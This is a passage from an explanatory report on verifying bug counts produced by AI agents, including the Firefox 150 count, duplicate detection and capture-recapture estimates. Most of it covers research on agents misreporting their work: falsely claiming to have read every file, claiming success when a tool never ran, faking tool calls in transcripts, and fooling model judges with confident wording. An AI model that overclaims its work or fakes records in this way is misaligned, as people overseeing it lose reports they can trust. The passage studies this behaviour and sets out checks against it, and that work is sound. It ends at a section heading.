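Each fix has to be narrow for this to work. Suppose the checker first makes the program reject any photograph with more than 1,000 bytes of text. If the reproducers for the first three bugs all use very long text, 28 reports stop failing at once, and the checker counts five bugs instead of seven. But a 300-byte caption still overflows the 256 bytes set aside for it, so none of the three mistakes is gone. To catch this, the checker can confirm that the change corrects the line identified in each merged report. The checker can also try a new input for each report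 that avoids the fix's most obvious condition, which here is text over 1,000 bytes.

Klees and colleagues examined a change to cxxfilt that brought in a batch of improvements from another copy of the code. They split it by hand into five separate fixes. If they had treated it as one fix, they would have counted five bugs instead of nine.

A fix can also be too narrow. If the checker adds the length check only to the thumbnail code, the program still crashes when it opens the file, and one bug counts as two. Someone who knows the program can help decide where the check belongs.

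After a fix, a reproducer may fail in a new place because its input triggers a second bug that the first one had hidden. The checker should then count the second bug as well. A crash may also disappear by accident, since almost any change to a program can move things around in memory. In the cxxfilt experiment, four inputs stopped crashing after changes that the researchers had no reason to think would affect them, and the researchers left those inputs unassigned. Running each reproducer several times with a crash detector on makes such accidents less likely.

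Sheng and colleagues avoid using fixes so that their results don't depend on whether a developer's patch is correct and complete. That is sensible for a benchmark that has to grade thousands of inputs automatically, but anyone who publishes a bug count should at least check the patches for the serious bugs. The method also needs reproducers. When two reports are based only on reading code, someone has to compare their explanations and judge whether a single change would fix both.

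A random sample can be used to estimate the share of distinct bugs only if the checker compares each sampled report with the entire list. Removing duplicates only within the sample badly overstates that share. Suppose 1,000 reports describe 500 bugs, each reported twice, and a checker draws 100 reports. The chance that a sampled report's duplicate is also in the sample is only about one in ten, so the sample will contain about five pairs. About 95 per cent of the sampled reports will therefore look distinct, when the true share is 50 per cent.

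### Searching for bugs that someone already knew

The seven remaining bugs are distinct from one another, but other people may have reported them already. A quick first step is to run each reproducer on the newest development version. If the reproducer no longer fails, someone has probably fixed the bug. To find out when, the checker can test the version halfway between the old one and the new one, then keep halving the range that contains the change. With 812 versions, this takes about ten tests. The date of the change shows whether the fix came before the agent's report.

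If the newest version still fails, the next step is to search the project's bug reports, mailing lists, documentation and CVE records. Function and file names are better search terms than report titles, which vary with the author. The search should include closed reports, since maintainers may have already considered the behaviour and decided not to change it.

An outsider can't complete this search, because projects keep reports of security flaws private. Mozilla, for example, normally withholds the details for several months after it ships a fix. An outsider can claim only that a bug did not appear in public records on a given date. A maintainer with access to the private reports can give a firmer answer.

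Even public records can be unclear about who found a bug. Mozilla (2026) credits CVE-2026-6772, a flaw in the cryptography library that Firefox uses, to a reporter called sseehra, but Anthropic lists the same CVE number among its own findings. The lists don't show whether the two found the flaw separately or sseehra was working with Anthropic. Adding Anthropic's total to everyone else's would count this flaw twice, so anyone combining totals should check for shared CVE numbers.

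### The 271 bugs in Firefox 150

One CVE record can cover many bugs, and this caused the best-known dispute over an AI bug count. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's security advisory for the same release listed 41 CVE records at the time (now 43), only three of which credited people using Claude.

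flyingpenguin concluded that the claim had collapsed, because 271 is about 90 times as many as three. The post considered whether the missing bugs might be in three of the records, which each cover a group of memory errors, but rejected this because those records credited Mozilla's engineers and not Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* guessed that many of the bugs were too minor for a CVE record. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* came closer to the answer, explaining that the headline counted individual defects and that many of them were inside the group records.

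In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained the numbers. Mozilla gives each flaw that an outsider reports its own record, but groups the ones its own staff find. Firefox 150 had three such groups:

| Record | Bugs covered |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 |
| Total | 316 |

The groups contain more than 271 bugs because they also include ones that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by hand or with other models. They don't credit Anthropic because Mozilla's engineers ran the model themselves. The three records that credit people using Claude are for bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier. Those bugs aren't part of the 271, so comparing 271 with three compares two separate sets of bugs.

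The 271 also leaves out some bugs that the model found. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Outsiders reported 41 of these, and Mozilla found the 271 and another 111. Roughly a third of the 111 also came from Mythos Preview, but Mozilla fixed them in releases other than Firefox 150.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low, so SecurityWeek's guess that many were minor was largely wrong. Mozilla's engineers usually rate a bug high when a crash detector reports a dangerous kind of memory error. They assume that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort, even if nobody has built a working attack.

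None of the 271 vulnerabilities was rated critical, which Mozilla reserves for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. Schneier (2026) called them zero-days in the title *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. The title is defensible if a zero-day is any flaw the developers didn't know about, but it is wrong for readers who take the word to mean a flaw that attackers already use.

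The critics were right that Mozilla had changed the unit it counted. In February, Mozilla credited Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. According to flyingpenguin, the advisory for that release also credited Anthropic with exactly 22 records, from 112 reports Anthropic had sent. All 112 were real, but some may have been duplicates, and Mozilla may have fixed others without giving them their own records.

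The 271 figure counts every security bug that Mozilla fixed from the later model's findings for that release, while the earlier model's 22 counts only bugs with their own CVE records. A fair figure for the earlier model is between 22 and 112, so the increase was between about 2.4 and 12 times. That range doesn't isolate the model's improvement, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own harness and run it on many machines at once.

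Outsiders still can't confirm the count of 271. The group records link to individual bugs, but Mozilla has made only a dozen of the reports public, and the advisory doesn't show which bugs came from which method. The best reason to trust that the bugs are distinct is that Mozilla's staff had to fix them. More than 100 people contributed code, and developers tend to notice when they fix the same mistake twice.

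### One finding with two CVE records

Conversely, one finding can have more than one CVE record. At least four of the findings Anthropic has published have two each. One of them, in the operating system FreeBSD, combines an error in the terminal-handling code with another in the memory-management code. Together, they give a user full control of the machine. A developer can fix either error without fixing the other, so two records fit the CVE rule, even though Anthropic counts one finding.

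For the other three, in wolfSSL, FreeRDP and open62541, both records have the same title, and the dashboard gives no reason for the second. The project may have needed another fix, or two organisations may each have issued a number for the same flaw. Counting CVE records gives eight for these four findings. With Firefox 150, the same method gives three for 316 bugs.

### What overlap between two searches can reveal

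Duplicates are a nuisance in a total, but they can help to estimate how many bugs nobody has found. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. The method is called capture-recapture, and its basic formula is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by the two searches, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total.

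Suppose one agent found 40 distinct bugs in a program and another found 30, including 12 of the first agent's. The second agent therefore found 30 per cent of the first agent's bugs. If its 30 bugs are also 30 per cent of all the bugs in the program, the program has 100. The two agents found 58 between them, so about 42 would remain.

The estimate depends heavily on careful checking. If the checker misses four of the 12 matches, m falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 150. False positives also raise the estimate, because they add to n₁ or n₂ but are unlikely to match anything. When m is only two or three, one match more or less changes the estimate greatly.

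The formula also assumes that the two searches are independent, so a bug found by the first is no more likely than other bugs to be found by the second. Two similar models break this assumption because they learned from similar text and tend to find the same bugs. This makes m larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate comes out too low.

The results from Sheng and colleagues allow a rough test of the formula, because each of their 77 challenges contains at least one confirmed bug. Opus 4.8 crashed 60 of the programs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed 50, with 46 in common. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 46, or about 65. The two models crashed 64 between them, so the estimate suggests that they missed only one, when they missed 13. Pairing Opus with Haiku gives a worse estimate. Haiku crashed 35 programs, all of which Opus also crashed, so the estimate is exactly 60, which suggests that Opus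 missed nothing. This test counts programs, not individual bugs, but it shows that the formula's estimates are too low. Some challenges were hard for all three models, and the formula can't account for bugs that every search misses.

The estimate can instead be too high if the searches cover different parts of the code. For example, two copies of an agent that start on different files will find few of the same bugs. If they find none in common, the formula gives no estimate.

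It is better to pair the agent with a method that misses bugs for different reasons, such as fuzzing or human review, provided both search the same version of the code. Even then, some bugs are hard for any method to find, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. The duplicate reports on the Linux list came from people using the same tools, so they don't show that Linux is running out of bugs.

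## How to compare the agent's account with what it did

An agent usually ends a run with a message about its work, such as "I reviewed every file and verified each issue". This claim can be false even if every bug on the list is real, new and fairly rated. A reader who believes it will then wrongly trust the rest of the code too.

Such a message can go wrong in several ways, which call for different checks. These examples use the invented photograph program again:

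| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | The agent reports a missing length check, but other code already rejects long captions | Testing the reported bug |
| False success | The agent says its fix works, but the program still crashes | Running the program |
| Overclaim | The agent says it read all 400 files, but it opened 60 | The transcript |
| Undisclosed gap | The agent opened 60 of the 400 files and doesn't mention the other 340 | The transcript |

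Testing the bugs is therefore no substitute for reading the transcript.

### How OverclaimBench measures coverage

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on overclaims and undisclosed gaps. The researchers built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. They planted defects in each folder.

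| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission for the first account only |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
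| Sprint planning from a backlog of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

All the tasks are feasible. No tools are broken, and each folder is short enough for any of the proprietary models to read at once. The prompts ask the agent to say how it scoped its review and don't encourage it to cheat.

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

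The researchers measured coverage from the transcripts. Before the runs, they collected every line of text that appears in only one file. A file counts as touched if one of these lines appears in the output of a tool call, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed it along with others. Seeing only the file's name is not enough. Lines read by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work, also count.

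This measure is generous because one line of a long file is enough. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. For each of these runs, a model judge (Claude Opus 4.8) used the agent's final message, its report and the list of untouched files to decide whether the agent had disclosed the gap, left it undisclosed or falsely claimed a complete review.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
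|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together, the two groups make up 80.4 per cent of the incomplete runs and 55 per cent of all runs.

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 looked at only one of 240 proofs but said it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", but it hadn't opened 46 of them, including the one with the defect its review missed. Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the text falsely claimed to have read all of it about as often as agents that had seen almost everything, so a confident claim isn't evidence that the agent read most of the text.

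An agent's account can omit a gap in its work even when every statement in the account is true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. The agent had never opened 85 of the modules and didn't mention this.

### How the models differed

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim | Incomplete runs: gap undisclosed | Incomplete runs: gap disclosed |
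|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
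| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

How the models rank on honesty depends on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 looks by far the most honest if only explicit false claims matter, but its reports usually didn't mention its gaps. Opus 5's reports either disclosed a gap or falsely denied it, and it had the lowest share of misleading reports overall. Every model's reports disclosed less than half of its gaps.

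### Whether the false claims hid anything

An agent could skip files that contain nothing important, in which case its false claim would do little harm. The planted defects test this:

| Outcome of the run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
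| Disclosed the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Runs with a false claim missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. This comparison pools all five tasks, so part of the difference may be due to some tasks being harder both to finish and to get right. But skipped text clearly mattered, because agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool output and only 1.8 per cent otherwise.

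Agents that disclosed gaps in their search missed the most defects, but many of their runs came from the proof task, where defects were harder to spot. An honest message lets the reader see which files still need to be searched, but it doesn't mean the search was better.

### Whether selective reading is a fair excuse

Good reviewers may search for risky functions and skip files that only define constants, especially if the client wants a one-page brief. So the figure of 67.9 per cent, on its own, shows little more than that the agents were selective.

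The false claims are harder to excuse because an agent can disclose that it read selectively. In one release check, Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full and only searched the other 120 or so for particular patterns. It left 54 files untouched, and the run still counted as an honest disclosure.

The measure counts a file as untouched if the agent searched it and found no match, because such a search displays none of the file's lines. This would be unfair to an agent that said it had searched every file, but the judge's rule for a false claim applies only to agents that said they read files in full.

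Undisclosed gaps are more debatable, since the agent may have said nothing false. But the prompt asked about the scope of the review, and an answer that omits most of the files is a poor one. Excluding these runs leaves 409 false claims, or 36 per cent of all runs.

The generous measure also misses some overclaims. An agent that saw one line of every file and then claimed to have read them all in full would count as having touched every file. In that group, 17.8 per cent of runs had seen less than half of the lines.

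### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether handing parts of a long review to subagents would help. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in half and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
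| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews much better, but those that were still incomplete were more likely to be misleading. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. Their figures also support a more favorable reading, since the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The incomplete reviews may also differ between the two conditions. With subagents, for example, a review may be incomplete because one subagent skipped a few files without telling the main agent.

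### How far to trust the benchmark

The count of incomplete runs comes directly from the transcripts, but the split between disclosed, undisclosed and falsely denied gaps depends on the model judge. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each incomplete run eight times, all eight labels matched for 91.1 per cent of the runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether a gap was undisclosed or falsely denied, which doesn't affect the number of misleading runs. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels.

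The rates also apply to unusually demanding work. The researchers used large, nested folders partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Five tasks are too few to conclude that two thirds of ordinary code reviews are incomplete, but the results do show that current agents often describe a search they did not carry out, even without any pressure to lie.

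### When the agent says the task is done

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) tested whether a completed task actually works, which OverclaimBench does not. It used work that bug-finding agents often do. An agent had to install an analysis tool, such as a fuzzer, build a program and run the tool on it. The researchers tried four agent designs, with four models each, on 35 combinations of tool and program.

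They compared the agents' own claims of success with a manual check. A researcher reran each setup and looked for evidence that the tool had analysed the right program, such as warnings that named its files. These are some of the results:

| Agent design and model | Claimed success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 98% | 6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
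| ExecutionAgent, GPT-5-nano | 30% | 40% |
| AnalysisAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 91% |
| AnalysisAgent, Gemini-3-Flash | 97% | 94% |

In some false successes, the agent stopped once the tool printed its version number or help text. In others, it ran the tool on a toy example, or built the program and never analysed it. If such an agent then says that fuzzing found no crashes, the claim may be true but worthless, because the fuzzer never ran on that program.

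Agents can also understate their success. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent obtained three correct warnings about curl, but an outdated status message led it to treat the environment as broken, and the run counted as a failure. ExecutionAgent's understatement in the table may be partly due to chance, since the claimed rates average three runs and the researchers verified only one. One person did most of the verification, and the models were small or inexpensive and have since been surpassed by newer ones.

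### Evidence from real work and from developers

Agents misreport their work in real use as well as in benchmarks. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its work. Typically, it said that a feature, test run or upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that it had not.

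Because this is a share of complaints rather than sessions, it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. It also leaves out false claims that the developer missed or corrected without complaining. A model did the sorting, though people who checked a sample of 200 episodes judged 93 per cent genuine. Complaints became rarer over time, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. That growth was not statistically significant when command-line tools and code editors were analysed separately, so it may partly reflect a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting is a more common complaint.

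Developers of AI models now discuss the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. They also quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls the model the company's most aligned so far on an automated audit, but also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

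Other results from these cards are encouraging. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 card, reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Fable 5 and 3.7 per cent for Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, also saw improved honesty in that model's card, especially in work as an agent.

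Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 per cent of its OverclaimBench runs. The tests probably measure different abilities. In Anthropic's, the model has to summarise a session that contains failures, whereas in OverclaimBench nothing fails and the agent has to keep track of files it never opened. A model could have learned to admit visible failures without learning to notice what it left out.

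### Why agents claim too much

The leading explanation is that training rewards work that looks complete. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks and reinforcing the ones that score well. If the grader sees only a convincing final message, an agent that skips half the files but claims to have read them all earns the same score as one that did read them all. An agent that admits skipping files may score lower than both.

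Smyth and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it. Their most direct support is that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. This suggests that the remedy was too narrow, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because a model can learn to admit that a task is impossible and still exaggerate its work on a long but feasible one.

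A related possibility is that the training tasks were too easy. If agents nearly always finished the work they reported, training never separated doing the work from saying it was done. The difference would appear only later, on tasks tedious enough to make skipping work worthwhile. This explanation fits the results about as well as the first, and nobody has yet run an experiment that could distinguish them.

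The feedback an agent gets while it works may also mislead it. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. A wrong field name caused an immediate error, but a poor business decision did not. The agent once invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge, and its code ran without errors. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The paper suggests that training on code teaches agents to assume a task is complete once the program runs. This explanation is plausible but again untested.

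There is better evidence that the harness matters. In the experiment by Bouzenia and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 overstated its success by 43 percentage points in one agent design and by 3 in another. The second design made the agent work in stages, shortened long logs and required evidence before the agent could stop. Both designs used the same model, so its training can't explain the difference. An operator can therefore reduce false claims of success without waiting for a better model, though the experiment doesn't show that the same changes would stop agents from claiming to have read files they never opened.

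Some false claims of verification may come from recognising a familiar argument instead of checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the step correctly without noting the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the defective one had none. The model had read the whole file, and a transcript would show that.

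None of these explanations requires the agent to intend to deceive anyone, and neither does the definition of overclaiming.

### Whether agents can tell that they have succeeded

Agents sometimes attach a confidence to their work, such as "90 per cent sure that this bug is real". The number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the findings with that label hold up. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) writes the goal for a whole task as

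cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

where cₜ is the confidence the agent states at step t, hₜ is everything that has happened so far, and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds.

Agents fall well short of this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent using the same model then read each proposed solution and, without running tests, estimated the chance that it was correct.

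| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A team can use past results to correct estimates that run too high. If only 40 per cent of its agent's "90 per cent" findings hold up, it can read 90 as 40. But this doesn't help it pick out the good findings, because for that the agent has to give higher estimates to its successes than to its failures. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. It did 58 per cent of the time for the GPT model, 55 for Claude and 51 for Gemini, when guessing would give 50.

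Telling the second agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. In one case, an agent that was asked whether a one-line fix was correct put the chance at 85 per cent. An agent told to find problems noticed that another function would still leave out the new data, and put the chance at 25 per cent. The fix failed. Across all the tasks, this instruction lowered the GPT model's estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. The other two models seemed to get better at telling good solutions from bad ones, but the differences could be due to chance.

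Asking the agent during the work doesn't solve the problem, because it may be overconfident then too. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks were on average 77 per cent confident of success at the halfway point, but only 31 per cent of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65 per cent, still about twice the success rate.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it succeeded than its stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success better from the internal states of three small open models than from the models' output. Someone who receives a bug count from a company has no access to such data, and the result may not hold for much larger models.

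### How to check the final message against the transcript

A reader who has the transcript can test the agent's account directly:

1. Split the final message into separate claims, each about one action or one result.
2. For each claim, write down which tool call and which output would have to exist if it were true.
3. Look for them in the transcript.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or untraceable.

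A claim is contradicted if the transcript shows a different result, or if the transcript is complete and the action isn't in it. A claim is untraceable if part of the record is missing or the wording is too vague to test. For example, "I cross-checked the files" could mean that the agent read them or only compared their names.

Suppose an agent searches a small version of the photograph program, with eight source files. Its final message states that it reviewed all eight files and found three bugs, that it reproduced each bug, that nobody had reported any of them before, and that the project's tests pass with its fixes. This is the invented transcript:

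| Step | Tool call | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the source files | Eight file names |
| 2 | Open caption.c | All 210 lines |
| 3 | Open the start of thumbnail.c | 120 of 480 lines |
| 4 | Search all files for calls that copy memory | One line each from caption.c, thumbnail.c and camera.c |
| 5 | Build the program with AddressSanitizer and run the tests | All 43 tests pass |
| 6 | Open a photograph with a long caption | Overflow in caption.c |
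| 7 | Open a photograph with a long camera name | Overflow in camera.c |
| 8 | Open a photograph with a huge width | The program exits normally |
| 9 | Ask a subagent to search for earlier reports | "No earlier reports found" |
| 10 | Edit caption.c, camera.c and thumbnail.c | Files saved |

The harness saved the subagent's answer but not its tool calls. The checker reaches these verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
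|---|---|---|
| It reviewed all eight files | Lines from three files appear, and only one file appears in full | Contradicted |
| It reproduced the caption bug | Step 6 | Supported |
| It reproduced the camera name bug | Step 7 | Supported |
| It reproduced the thumbnail bug | The program exited normally in step 8 | Contradicted |
| Nobody had reported the bugs before | Only the subagent's summary survives | Untraceable |
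| The tests pass with its fixes | The tests ran in step 5, before the edits in step 10 | Contradicted |

The thumbnail bug may still be real, since the agent read some of the code, but it goes back to being a candidate. Someone else still needs to run the reproducers for the two supported claims on a clean copy.

In a long run with hundreds of tool calls, it makes sense to start with claims that contain "all", "every" or "each", because a single missing file or test disproves them. A short program can check the claims about files using OverclaimBench's method, which looks for lines that occur in only one file. It also helps to record the share of each file's lines that the agent read, so that a file doesn't count as fully read when the agent saw only one line of it.

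The check only works if the harness records the transcript where the agent can't change it, because a log the agent wrote itself is just another of its claims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. An investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. The transcript should also include the subagents' tool calls, which would have shown the checker in the example whether the subagent searched the project's bug reports.

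## Whether another model can do the checking

Checking one report can take a person hours, and reports arrive faster than people can read them. Reports and enquiries to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine to roughly 70 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

One way to check a model's findings is to give them to a second model. Maintainers already do something similar with submitted code changes. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet submissions. How much a second model adds depends mainly on whether it only reads the report or has to run something.

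### Reading a report, arguing over it or running it

Take the false report about the photograph program, where code in another file already rejects overlong captions.

The simplest checker reads the report and judges whether it is correct. If the report quotes the caption code and explains the overflow clearly, the checker will probably agree, because the report doesn't mention the other file.

In a debate, some models defend the report and others attack it. An attacking model has a reason to check what happens to the photograph before the copying starts, and it may look for the code that rejects long captions. If it doesn't find that code, both sides will argue from the same incomplete information.

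A checking model can be required to build the program, open the photograph and return the output. In this example the program refuses the photograph, so there is no crash to report. The output is much better evidence than a model's opinion, but a model can still choose an unrealistic set-up or invent the output, so ordinary software should do the final run and save the result.

A publisher who announces that "a second model verified every finding" could mean any of these.

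### How model judges handled false claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested checkers that only read, using two sets of recorded runs in which a program had already determined whether each agent succeeded. The study covers false success in general, not bug reports specifically.

The first set comes from tau2-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A simulated customer makes a request, such as for a refund, and a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures (36 per cent), the agent's closing message claimed that it had done the job. The share ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking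 that it had.

The second set comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to run errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, and separate tests check the state of the apps. Two of the four agent designs never recorded a failure, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that recorded nothing. Of the remaining runs, 1,879 failed the tests, and the agent had recorded success in 1,425 of those (75.8 per cent).

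This is a share of failures, but someone reading an agent's claim wants to know how often such claims are false. By the study's counts, the same agents recorded success 2,014 times in all, so about 71 per cent of their success claims were false. The agents used models that are now very old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the rate for current models could be much lower.

Advani then asked model judges whether each agent had completed its task. A judge's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run from a comparison group. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

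| Runs | Comparison group | Best model judge | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Real successes | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld | Failures the agent admitted | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The detector is a small statistical program that learns from labelled runs. On AppWorld, its only input is the sequence of calls the agent made to the apps. It learned, for example, that an agent that repeatedly fetches payment histories and then stops has probably falsely claimed success. An agent that tries several times to place an order is more likely to admit failure.

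### Why the judges were misled

In customer service, the judges took confident wording as evidence that the task was complete. But an agent can write "Your refund has been processed" whether or not the refund exists. Among runs that had all failed, three of the judges rated those with such wording 0.27 to 0.36 closer to completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. Removing the closing message helped the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only slightly. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent never saw, didn't help much either.

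AppWorld has no closing messages, and the judges instead tended to take a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of completion, even if none of the calls changed anything. Advani told them that an agent that only reads data cannot complete a task that requires a change. With this hint, GPT-4o improved from 0.39 to 0.54, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 0.27, its worst result.

A model can make the same mistakes when it judges bug reports. A report that mentions AddressSanitizer, includes a stack trace and describes a long investigation looks verified, but a model that only reads the report can't tell whether any of that happened.

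### How far the detector's lead goes

Every run in the AppWorld comparison had failed, so 0.54 and 0.95 measure how well each method separates failures the agent denied from failures it admitted. The agent's own recorded status already separates the two perfectly. Only the customer service test measured how well each method separates true claims of success from false ones, and the detector's lead is smaller there.

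Another of the study's comparisons exaggerates the detector's lead over the best judge. Advani reports that if people review the most suspicious tenth of the runs, the detector catches 72 per cent of the false successes and the judge catches 13 per cent. But the precision figures published with these results imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the runs the detector was tested on and nearly half of the runs the judge was tested on. Even a perfect judge could not have caught much more than a fifth of its false successes by flagging a tenth of its runs.

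The detector also depends on its training data. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest version's AUROC recovered to around 0.8. To build such a detector for a bug-finding agent, someone would first have to check a few hundred of that agent's runs by other means. Even in the detector's own setting, half of the runs it flagged at the 10 per cent level were false alarms.

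None of the judges could check the database, which would have settled each case. Such access may matter. In the phone company's tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the state of the system, only 3 per cent of failures were false successes, compared with nearly half for the airline and the shop. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one set of tasks, which may differ from the others in other ways.

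### How Microsoft's MDASH checks its own findings

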